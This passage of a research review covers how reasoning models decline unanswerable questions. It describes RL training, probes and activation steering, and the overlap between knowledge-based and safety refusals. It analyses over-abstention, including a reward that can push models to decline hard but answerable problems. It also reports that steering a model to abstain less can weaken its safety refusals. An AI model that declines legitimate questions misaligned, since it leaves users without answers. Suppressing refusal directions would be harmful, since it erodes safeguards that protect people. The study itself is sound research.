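A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention recall in both reasoning and ordinary models without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this addresses what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But the prompt adds no information about any particular question. If a model given the prompt declines more of the questions it should decline and few of those it should answer, it could already tell many of them apart.

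### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly, on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem doesn't mention, or deleting the question.

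In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 and erases one of them, and the rest average 35 7/17. The edited version omits the starting number. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Two of the researchers checked 300 edited problems and found that 87% were unanswerable, so roughly one in eight of the training problems meant to be unanswerable may have had a solution. The test set contains only problems that people verified.

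Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, yet ordinary reinforcement learning cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. These are relative drops from a low starting point, since the models' average refusal rates on unanswerable questions were at most about 20% before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of human-written unanswerable word problems, fell from 30% to 8%.

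Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, factual questions | Declined, edited problems | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
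| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition with 40 problems, and by at most five points on the other four sets of solvable problems. The smallest model hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data.

Training on mathematics also made the models decline unanswerable factual questions. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions might also have declined many answerable ones.

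The reward could encourage this kind of over-caution. Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p its chance of solving the problem if it does have an answer. Declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so declining pays when

q / (1 − q) > p

Ordinary training includes no unanswerable problems, so declining is never rewarded. If 10% of the problems were unanswerable and a model couldn't tell which, it would do best to decline any problem that it had less than a one-in-nine chance of solving if the problem was answerable. The model may therefore decline some problems because they are hard rather than because they are unanswerable.

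### False answers to ordinary questions

A model that declines less often may also give more false answers to questions that do have an answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with six ordinary counterparts on three tests of factual accuracy (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA) and reported much higher hallucination rates in the reasoning models on all three. They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. This sample excludes questions on which reasoning helped.

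Their explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer. If the model answers correctly with probability p, a sampled response produces an update of some size g with probability p, and no update otherwise. The variance of the update is then p(1 − p)g². Relative to the square of the average update, it is

(1 − p) / p

This ratio is 1 when p = 0.5 and 99 when p = 0.01. On hard questions, the model learns nothing from most samples and occasionally makes a large update. Li and Ng add that the model has to keep its outputs varied to find any rewarded answer, which leads it to produce more false statements. If it settles on one wrong answer, every sample earns zero reward, so training cannot correct it.

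This explanation has gaps. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so they could at most have inherited the problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), also presents evidence that basic reinforcement learning tends to make outputs less varied, which conflicts with the claim about varied outputs. The survey describes the wider question as unsettled, citing work by Yao and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone increased it.

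Li and Ng's remedy adds a reward for each sentence of the trace: +1 if reference evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. They report fewer hallucinations and better performance on mathematics, but the method requires reference evidence for the training questions.

### Newer models and shorter traces

The abstention problem persists in more recent models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop as soon as the model detected this. Even so, all seven were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others. Their instruction-tuned counterparts were, overall, better at declining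 than at answering. This contrast may overstate how much reasoning training reduces abstention, because the training can also widen the gap by improving performance on the answerable questions.

The reasoning models wrote traces at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Yet when they identified what information was missing, they did so within about the first quarter of the trace. In a small experiment with 24 questions, 83 people declined more reliably than the models and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

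Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four models with a reward that penalises reasoning after this point. If a trace has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Suppose the model notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly declines. It earns about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences but only 0.63 if it continues to 40.

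The trained models declined unanswerable questions more often, by an average of 15 to 18 percentage points (the paper gives two figures), and their traces were 44% shorter. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simple length penalty.

The title attributes the better abstention to efficient reasoning, but rewarding correctness alone also improved abstention while barely shortening the traces. Most of the improvement probably came from the training data, in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. The efficiency term mainly reduced token use, without lowering accuracy as the simple length penalty did.

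### Noticing without declining

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, describe two ways reasoning models fail on the edited problems of Song and colleagues. In a hallucinated answer, the model invents the missing fact, as when one model assumed a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In what they call cognitive fixation, the model goes over the problem repeatedly until it reaches the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after writing that information may be missing.

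Fixation, in which the model never finishes, was a more common failure than inventing an answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B declined 17% of the unanswerable problems, invented an answer to 28% and never finished 55%. Qwen3-8B declined 47%, invented an answer to 17% and never finished 36%.

To find out whether the models had recognised the defect, Liu and colleagues interrupted failed traces at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model said "I don't know" at one of these points. It could also often explain why the problem was unanswerable, but this is weaker evidence because the request for an explanation revealed that the problem had no answer.

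A linear probe on the activations gave better evidence. It distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more accurately as the trace progressed, mostly reaching above 80% accuracy by the end.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether a model noticed that information was missing and whether it declined to answer. For the first, they used a language model to check each reasoning trace for an explicit acknowledgement of the missing information.

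| Model and method | Noticed | Declined | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With a prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With a prompt to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
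| With reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

When their reasoning traces mentioned that a question lacked information, the unchanged models still declined only about 40% of the time. But most of their failures to decline occurred when the trace never mentioned the missing information. This was true of about two thirds of the failures by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which failed to decline 81.4% of the questions.

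Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it is not. Both models then declined almost every time they detected a gap in the question. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the training raised correct abstention by 69.9 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 5.0 points. If answering an unanswerable question is as bad as failing an answerable one, the training is worthwhile when more than about 7% of users' questions are unanswerable.

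Qwen3-4B had much less trouble noticing defects in questions. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that it identified the defect in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions but still answered 42.7% of those. They reduced this to 4.5% by training the model on a single problem, which asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute but doesn't give the rate for the first 16.

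The model wrote responses to questions without any special instruction. A frozen copy of the model, instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions, then computed token probabilities for those responses, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. After ten updates, the model correctly declined 86.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 47.0%.

The training seems to have changed the model's ability to recognise unanswerable questions less than it changed when the model declines. A probe fitted to the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training (average AUROC 0.957 and 0.955).

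With the instruction but no training, the original model declined 74.8% of unanswerable questions and wrongly declined 0.6% of answerable ones. The trained model declined 86.1% and 3.2%, respectively. These rates give a d′ of 3.2 with the instruction alone and 2.9 after training, so the trained model declines more readily but is no better at choosing when. The estimate is rough because the 0.6% represents only two questions.

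Two studies of instruction-tuned models suggest why a model might recognise a defect in a problem but not act on it. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found that the direction separating impossible problems from answerable ones is nearly orthogonal to the direction behind refusals of harmful requests. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that components favouring an answer act early, while those favouring abstention act later and often fail to override them.

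### A probe that triggers a written instruction

Liu and colleagues use their probe to decide when to intervene. At the end of each segment of the trace, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts a paragraph into the trace with a warning that information may be missing. The paragraph also includes instructions not to make unstated assumptions, and to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on them. The system also lets the model end its trace early. The intervention acts on the text, so it is not activation steering.

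These are the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems from the dataset of Song and colleagues:

| Model | Declined, unanswerable | Right, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

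The probe's training problems came from the same dataset. On UMWP, which was not in the probe's training data, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points, and accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than 2 points.

Both parts of the intervention contribute. Without the option to end the trace early, R1-Distill-Llama-8B still failed to finish on 38% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 23% for the full method. Without the written instruction, it invented answers to 33%, compared with 28% with no intervention. Ending a trace early can evidently make the model guess when it would otherwise have failed to finish. Cheng and colleagues' confidence steering also shortens traces, so it might have the same effect on unanswerable questions, but they tested it only on questions with answers.

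Using the probe on the model's activations to decide when to intervene also worked better than using its intermediate answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B declined 74% of the unanswerable problems with the probe, but 42% when the system intervened as soon as an intermediate answer was "I don't know". The main experiments don't test giving every problem the same stern instruction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the probe's choice of problems. Li and Gu's results with a two-sentence prompt suggest that an instruction alone can help a lot.

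## Steering a model to decline or to answer

Adding a single vector to a model's activations can make it decline almost every question, and subtracting the vector can make it answer almost all of them. The published experiments provide little evidence that this helps a model choose which questions to decline. Steering mostly shifts the model's threshold for declining, and it often affects several kinds of declining at once, including refusals of harmful requests. A system that steered only when a probe flagged a question could be more selective, but most of the selectivity would come from the probe.

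### A direction for unanswerable questions

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B passages, each with a question about it. They instructed the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. For example, they paired a passage stating that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic with a question about what came after Early Gothic.

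They computed a difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions, separately for every layer and for several token positions at the end of the prompt. To choose among the resulting directions, they added each one to the activations and measured

log [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the reply begins with the first token of "unanswerable". They averaged this over a validation set in which half the questions had answers, and kept the direction with the highest average. This procedure favours a direction that pushes the model towards declining in general, whether or not the question deserves it.

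The chosen directions came from near the middle of both networks. The table shows the average effect of steering on four sets of questions. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two if half of the questions are unanswerable. Declining an unanswerable question counts as handling it correctly, and so does attempting an answerable one, even if the answer is wrong.

| Steering strength | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Share of refusals that were right | Questions handled correctly |
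|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% | 91% | 59% |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 50% | 51% |

At +2, the model declined nearly every question, so only about half of its refusals were right, the same as declining at random. At −2, most refusals were right, but the model attempted four fifths of the unanswerable questions. The paper plots the unsteered model's rates but does not give the numbers.

Calculated from these averages, d′ falls from 1.2 at −2 to 0.2 at +2, whereas a pure threshold shift would leave it unchanged. The estimate is rough because it pools different models and question sets, and some rates are close to 100%. Still, strong steering seems to have removed most of the models' ability to distinguish the two kinds of question.

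The same direction works much better for detecting unanswerable questions than for steering. Lavi and colleagues projected each question's unsteered activation onto it and called the question unanswerable if the result passed a threshold. Averaged over both models and the four question sets, this flagged 83% of the unanswerable questions and 17% of the answerable ones, an overall accuracy of 83%. It also did better than the models themselves when prompted to decline. The activations contain information about whether a question has an answer, but adding the same vector to every question cannot use it.

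### Questions that differ in one phrase

In those experiments, the answerable and unanswerable questions were about different things, so the direction may include differences that have nothing to do with declining. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs that share a template and differ only in the part that makes an answer impossible or inappropriate. They did this for three reasons to decline:

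| Reason to decline | Model should decline | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harmful request | Instructions for a harmful act | Instructions for planning a week's meals |

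For each reason, they took the difference in mean activations over 64 pairs and scaled it to length one. They then steered Qwen3-4B, mostly in its thinking mode, at one layer at a time, and tested the model on 128 new pairs per reason. They measured abstention on the questions the model should decline and over-abstention on the questions it should answer.

Steering worked best in the middle layers, while in the early layers it often made the output incoherent. Adding a direction raised abstention on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things. It could not raise abstention on harmful requests, because the model already declined all of them. In all three cases, the model also declined more questions that it should have answered. Subtracting a direction lowered abstention in all three cases. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect. The paper reports the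 rates only in plots, without exact figures, so d′ can't be calculated.

Itai and colleagues also built directions in the usual way, from separate collections of questions. For missing knowledge, they compared questions from a dataset about a fictional world with ordinary questions that people had typed into Google. These directions had weaker effects than the matched ones in every case. The matched pairs probably removed some irrelevant differences, such as differences in style between the two collections. But the test questions came from the same templates as the matched pairs, which gives the matched directions an advantage. A fairer comparison would use test questions built another way.

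The results with thinking switched off were nearly the same. Across layers, the effects in the two modes had an average correlation of 0.94 for abstention and 0.93 for over-abstention. Moderate steering caused too much abstention in both modes, even though a reasoning trace could have given the model a chance to notice that a steered refusal was unnecessary.

In one example, the question was when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, with no indication of which bill. Without steering, the model settled on 1940 in its trace and gave that as its answer. With the ambiguity direction added, the trace included the point that there had been several pieces of legislation, and the final answer was a request for the user to specify which one they meant. Itai and colleagues conclude that steering changed the model's recognition of uncertainty.

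The example shows that steering can affect the trace and the answer together in a sensible way. But a trace can also give a false reason for doubt. In the experiment by Nikas and colleagues, a steered model called a clear question about the Dalai Lama ambiguous. One would also have to read the steered traces for clear questions to tell whether the model recognises ambiguity or has just become more likely to call any question ambiguous. If it also claimed that a question naming one bill could refer to several, it would not have recognised the ambiguity in the example.

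The judge, another language model using the prompt from AbstentionBench, scored only whether the model declined. Subtraction made the model attempt more questions about real things, but nobody checked how many of the new answers were right. The missing-knowledge questions concern things that do not exist, so they do not test how the model handles questions like the Kelsham one, which has an answer that the model lacks.

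### Making a model more or less confident

Steering a model to be more confident in its answers might also make it decline less often. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B in the study where models answered multiple-choice questions and then got them again with an option to decline. Each question had four possible answers, and declining was option 5. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. Gemma answered with a single digit and wrote no reasoning trace.

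Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. It declined 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The vectors that produced these changes were small relative to the activations, at most 6% as long.

The extra answers were not especially good. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered was 59.2% when it declined most and 53.7% when it declined least. Multiplying by the share of questions it answered gives the following results over all questions:

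| Steering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 19.8% | 13.7% | 66.5% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 49.9% | 43.1% | 7.0% |

Between these two settings, Gemma's right answers fell by 30 percentage points and its wrong answers by 29. Making it decline two thirds of the questions raised its accuracy on the rest to only about four points above the 55.1% it scored in the first round, when it had to answer everything. One reason may be that the activations contained little information about whether an answer would be correct. At the token where the researchers steered, a probe predicted first-round correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

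The way Kumaran and colleagues built the vector makes the effect on abstention less surprising than it looks. They took activations from the second round, with the option to decline already in the prompt, and sorted questions by a margin:

m = confidence in the best answer − confidence in declining

Both confidences are rescaled probabilities of the digits the model might output. The vector is the average activation on 25 high-margin questions minus the average on 25 low-margin ones. The average confidence was 0.64 in the best answer and 0.12 in declining for the high-margin group, and 0.29 and 0.27 for the low-margin group.

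Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it declines exactly when m is negative. The vector therefore points from questions that Gemma almost declined to questions that it was far from declining, and adding the vector should reduce declining even if it has nothing to do with confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose this design so that the vector would capture confidence as Gemma uses it when deciding, and they followed the common advice to build a vector in the context where it will be applied. They also included only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and balanced the digits it had chosen. These precautions rule out some other explanations, but the vector could still reflect the margin rather than confidence.

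The analysis of how the steering works has the same problem. It attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence away from declining and toward the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But it measures the shift by the change in m, and the sign of m determines whether Gemma declines, so the shift was almost certain to account for a large share of the effect.

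A better test would use a vector built from the first round, when the prompt had no option to decline. If that vector changed how often Gemma declined in the second round, the change would be hard to explain without appealing to the model's confidence. Another useful control would be to add a constant to the score of option 5, since Dong and colleagues found that such adjustments usually matched steering on fixed-answer questions.

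The parts of the study without steering give better evidence for the role of confidence. In GPT-4o, first-round confidence affected declining about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict declining beyond what token probabilities could, as in Kumaran's follow-up study.

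In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o decline more often, and each 10-point increase raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by about one point. A written instruction can therefore also move the threshold, with a similarly modest gain in accuracy. The researchers leave open whether these results apply when uncertainty is spread over a long reasoning trace.

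### Lacking knowledge and refusing on safety grounds

A model may output "I can't help with that" because it lacks the answer or because it classifies the request as harmful. If one steering direction controlled both kinds of refusal, a researcher could not adjust the first without changing the second.

Estimates of the overlap vary widely. Du and Hu found that the directions for impossible problems and for refusing harmful requests were nearly at right angles. Itai and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.19 between their most effective directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests, which is small but well above the roughly 0.02 expected by chance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much higher values, from 0.70 to 0.79, in six models.

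The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and form within each set. For example, one prompt might ask how to find the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another how to find the number of a real private individual. The other two prompts are controls that ask for similar things the model can properly provide. The researchers kept a set only if all six models refused the first two prompts and answered the controls, so both directions had to reflect actual refusals. Itai and colleagues used knowledge questions and harmful instructions that came from different sources and had different forms. Son and colleagues also report the similarity at the layer where it was highest.

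They divide each direction into a part that both share and a part specific to one kind of refusal, and find that the shared part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. This adds nothing to the cosine. If two directions of length one have a cosine of s, the part of each that lies along the line midway between them has length

√((1 + s) / 2)

which is 0.94 when s is 0.75. Even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

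Their tests with probes are more informative. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals correctly classified 80% to 86% of knowledge refusals and their controls. A probe trained on knowledge refusals correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would get 50%. Son and colleagues take this to mean that the safety direction contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe learned only to detect invented names, which would work on its own kind of prompt but would not help with harmful requests about real people.

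One hypothesis is that a model's earlier layers determine whether it refuses and its later layers determine the grounds. Steering experiments partly fit this account. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that directions for different kinds of refusal acted like a single control. Strengthening any of them made a model refuse more often, even when requests were harmless. The directions differed in the kind of refusal they produced, which might cite a policy, ask for missing context or gently change the subject.

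In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of three kinds of unanswerable question (missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false assumptions), then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best fits all three. They tested it on Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, the last with thinking switched off. Adding this shared direction made the models decline 88% to 93% of trivia questions not used to build it. All of those questions had answers, and the unsteered models had attempted them, so the percentages measure unwarranted abstention.

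One of the questions was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and the correct answer was Cleopatra. Adding the abstention direction made Llama generate the false claim that there was no record of any such person. Adding the safety direction at the same strength made it generate only a statement that it couldn't provide information on that, with no reason given.

In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared the directions for abstention and safety refusal in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and removed each in turn to see whether the other kind of refusal survived. Lim and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the two kinds of refusal do not depend on the same dominant direction. But distinct directions can still interfere with each other, and Lim and colleagues found that steering a model to abstain less can also weaken its safety refusals.

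The interference varies by direction. When Itai and colleagues steered with the ambiguity direction, abstention changed on questions about invented things but not on harmful requests. Steering with either of the other two directions affected abstention on all three kinds of question. A direction built only from ambiguous questions might therefore make a model ask for clarification less often with less interference, though the evidence comes mainly from one small model.

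### Steering only when a probe fires

The obvious remedy for a threshold shift is to steer only the questions that need it. A probe would use the model's activations to classify each question, and the system would add the abstention direction only to those classified as unanswerable. The figures from Lavi and colleagues give a rough idea of how well this could work.

Suppose a system steers at +2 when the detector flags a question and at −2 when it does not, and that steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged questions. The model would then decline

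0.83 × 96.8% + 0.17 × 19.4% ≈ 83%

of the unanswerable questions and, by the same calculation, about 17% of the answerable ones. It would handle 83% of all questions correctly, compared with 51% or 59% at a fixed strength. But these are the detector's own rates, so a system could get the same result by printing "unanswerable" whenever the detector fired.

Gentler steering might add something, because the model could still overrule the detector when the question seemed clear. If the two made independent errors, an ideal combination would have

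d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The detector's d′ is about 1.9, and the model's is 1.2 at −2. If their errors were independent, combining them would give a d′ of 2.3 and handle 87% of questions correctly. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the detector reads the model's activations and so likely shares many of its errors. Steering could also lead the model to explain what is missing, which would be more useful to a reader than a fixed message if the explanation were true.

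*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests conditional steering, mainly on a model that answers questions about images. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features, to find some features associated with declining to answer and others associated with committing to an answer. The method strengthens the declining features and weakens the committing ones, and it steers more strongly when the declining features are already active.

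They also applied the method to mathematics questions from AbstentionBench with the small model Qwen3.5-2B. The share of unanswerable problems it declined rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. This is a much better trade-off than the fixed steering of Lavi and colleagues achieved. A simpler method, which rejected answers with low token probabilities, came close, declining 84.9% of the unanswerable problems with 68.9% accuracy on the answerable ones. The main results do not compare conditional steering with applying the same features at full strength to every question, so we can't tell from them how much the condition itself contributed.

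The condition also has to work on unfamiliar questions. Lavi and colleagues built a detector for Llama from one set of questions and tested it on another. It flagged 98% of the unanswerable questions but also 84% of the answerable ones, so a system that relied on it would have steered the model on almost every question. When they reset the threshold using labelled examples from the new set, the figures fell to 77% and 23%. The direction therefore transferred fairly well, but an operator would need labelled examples of each new kind of question to set the threshold.

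For some questions, a direction that steers well may not work as a detector. Itai and colleagues measured the distance between the activations for the two halves of their pairs, relative to the spread within each half. This separation grew in the middle layers for missing knowledge and harmful requests, but did not grow notably there for ambiguous questions, even though adding the ambiguity direction made the model ask for clarification.

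Hasanov and colleagues' method did slightly worse than no steering on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. They suggest that the gap in the evidence becomes apparent only once the model has started combining the facts, which is too late for a method that reads and steers only the prompt. In a reasoning model, a probe could check again at several points in the trace. Liu and colleagues' system does this, but it responds by inserting a written warning. Replacing the warning with a steering vector, at the same points and on the same problems, would show whether activation steering has any advantage over the warning.

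## What steering doubt does to hallucination

Steering a model towards doubt can reduce confident false statements, but mostly by making the model hedge them or decline to answer. In the most extensive experiment, by Ji and colleagues, the share of correct answers fell slightly in every test. Steering towards confidence has raised accuracy a little on short reasoning problems. But a model steered towards confidence or familiarity may invent facts about unfamiliar subjects. Nearly all of this evidence comes from answers of a few sentences at most.

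### Three ways a hallucination count can fall

Suppose a model writes that the Kelsham bridge opened in 1871, but the correct year is 1874. After steering, it might write "possibly 1871", decline to answer, or write 1874. All three responses remove the confident hallucination, but only the last gives the user the correct year.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. An intervention flags 20 of the 40 wrong answers and, by mistake, 10 of the right ones. The table shows what happens if the model hedges all 30 flagged answers, declines to give them, or rechecks them and fixes the wrong ones.

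| Result | Right | Wrong, stated confidently | Wrong, hedged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges | 60 (10 hedged) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Declines | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Corrects | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

A paper that counted only confident errors would report a 50% reduction in all three cases, but one that counted every false answer would report no improvement from hedging. Hedging and declining both leave the user with 70 plain answers, of which 50 are right, which raises the accuracy of plain answers from 60% to 71%. Hedging also gives the user 30 hedged answers to check, including 10 right ones that declining would discard.

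### Matching the wording to semantic entropy

Ji and colleagues tried to make a model's wording match its internal uncertainty. They tested four instruction-tuned models, without reasoning traces, on short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA.

Llama-3.1-70B scored how decisive each answer sounded, from 0 to 1, and the scores were averaged over several answers to the same question. Its instructions included scored examples, in which "I think" before an answer earned 0.8, "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" earned 0.6, and a reply that gave no answer earned 0. Verbal uncertainty is one minus this score, so it is about 0.4 for a strongly hedged answer and 1 for a refusal.

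The direction is the difference in means, at the last token of the question, between questions whose answers had a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9 and questions whose answers had 0.05 or below. Ordinary hedges score well below 0.9 on the judge's scale, so the high-uncertainty group probably consists mostly of questions that the model declined to answer. If so, the vector points towards refusal as much as towards hedging.

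An example in the paper fits this reading. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the Harlem River as the third river around Manhattan. With weak steering, it expressed uncertainty but still named the river. At ten times that strength, it wrote that it could not verify the name.

The same kind of judge selected the questions and scored the steered answers, which makes the test somewhat circular. Ji and colleagues therefore built a second direction from answers that resembled listed phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that direction also raised the judge's doubt scores.

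For internal uncertainty they used semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers and divided by its maximum, ln 10, so that it runs from 0 to 1. With s for this figure and u for verbal uncertainty, the steering strength for a question is

α = clip(s − u, 0, α_max)

The clip function keeps the result between zero and a cap. The ten Kelsham samples described earlier had a semantic entropy of 0.90, which gives s = 0.39. If the model normally states its answer flatly, with u = 0.05, the strength is 0.34. If it already hedges at u = 0.4, the gap s − u is negative and the clip function sets the strength to zero. The caps range from 0.4 for Mistral to 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, caps above 1 make sense only if the method also rescales the gap.

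The method steers the model only on questions that a detector flags as likely to lead to hallucinations. The detector is a logistic regression on the two uncertainties, and its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 across the three smaller models. On flagged questions, the method adds the vector at every token in roughly the second half of the layers.

### More refusals and slightly fewer right answers

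Steering doubt reduced confident hallucinations by a relative 29.6%, averaged over the four models. The table gives the percentage of questions with each outcome, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Wrong, stated confidently | Wrong, hedged | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
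| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Steering reduced confident hallucinations by an average of 11.9 percentage points. Hedged errors account for 5.4 of those points, and refusals for the other 6.5. If hedged errors also count as hallucinations, the relative reduction was only about 16%. Steering showed no sign of correcting answers, since the share of right answers fell for every model on every question set. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not necessarily fix a wrong answer.

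The steering was selective, though. It removed about four wrong answers for every right one, whereas declining at random would have removed more right answers than wrong ones. Accuracy on the questions the models still answered rose from 55% to 59%. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma along a fixed confidence direction, it lost one right answer for every wrong one. The selectivity here comes from using semantic entropy to choose which questions to steer and how strongly.

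Errors in that estimate explain some of the lost answers. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named Auroras Encore in all four samples that the paper prints. But the samples disagreed about the jockey and the winning time, which raised the semantic entropy to 1.83. The steered model then declined to answer, citing a lack of real-time data access. The opposite failure occurred when the model divided a third by a half and answered 6. Six of the ten samples also gave 6, and the other four broke off before giving an answer, but all ten were put in the same group. The semantic entropy was therefore zero, which gave the method no basis for adding doubt to the wrong answer.

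The paper also reports a 28.4% improvement in the alignment between verbal and semantic uncertainty, measured as the average relative drop in how often one was high while the other was low. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method uses the gap between them to set the steering strength.

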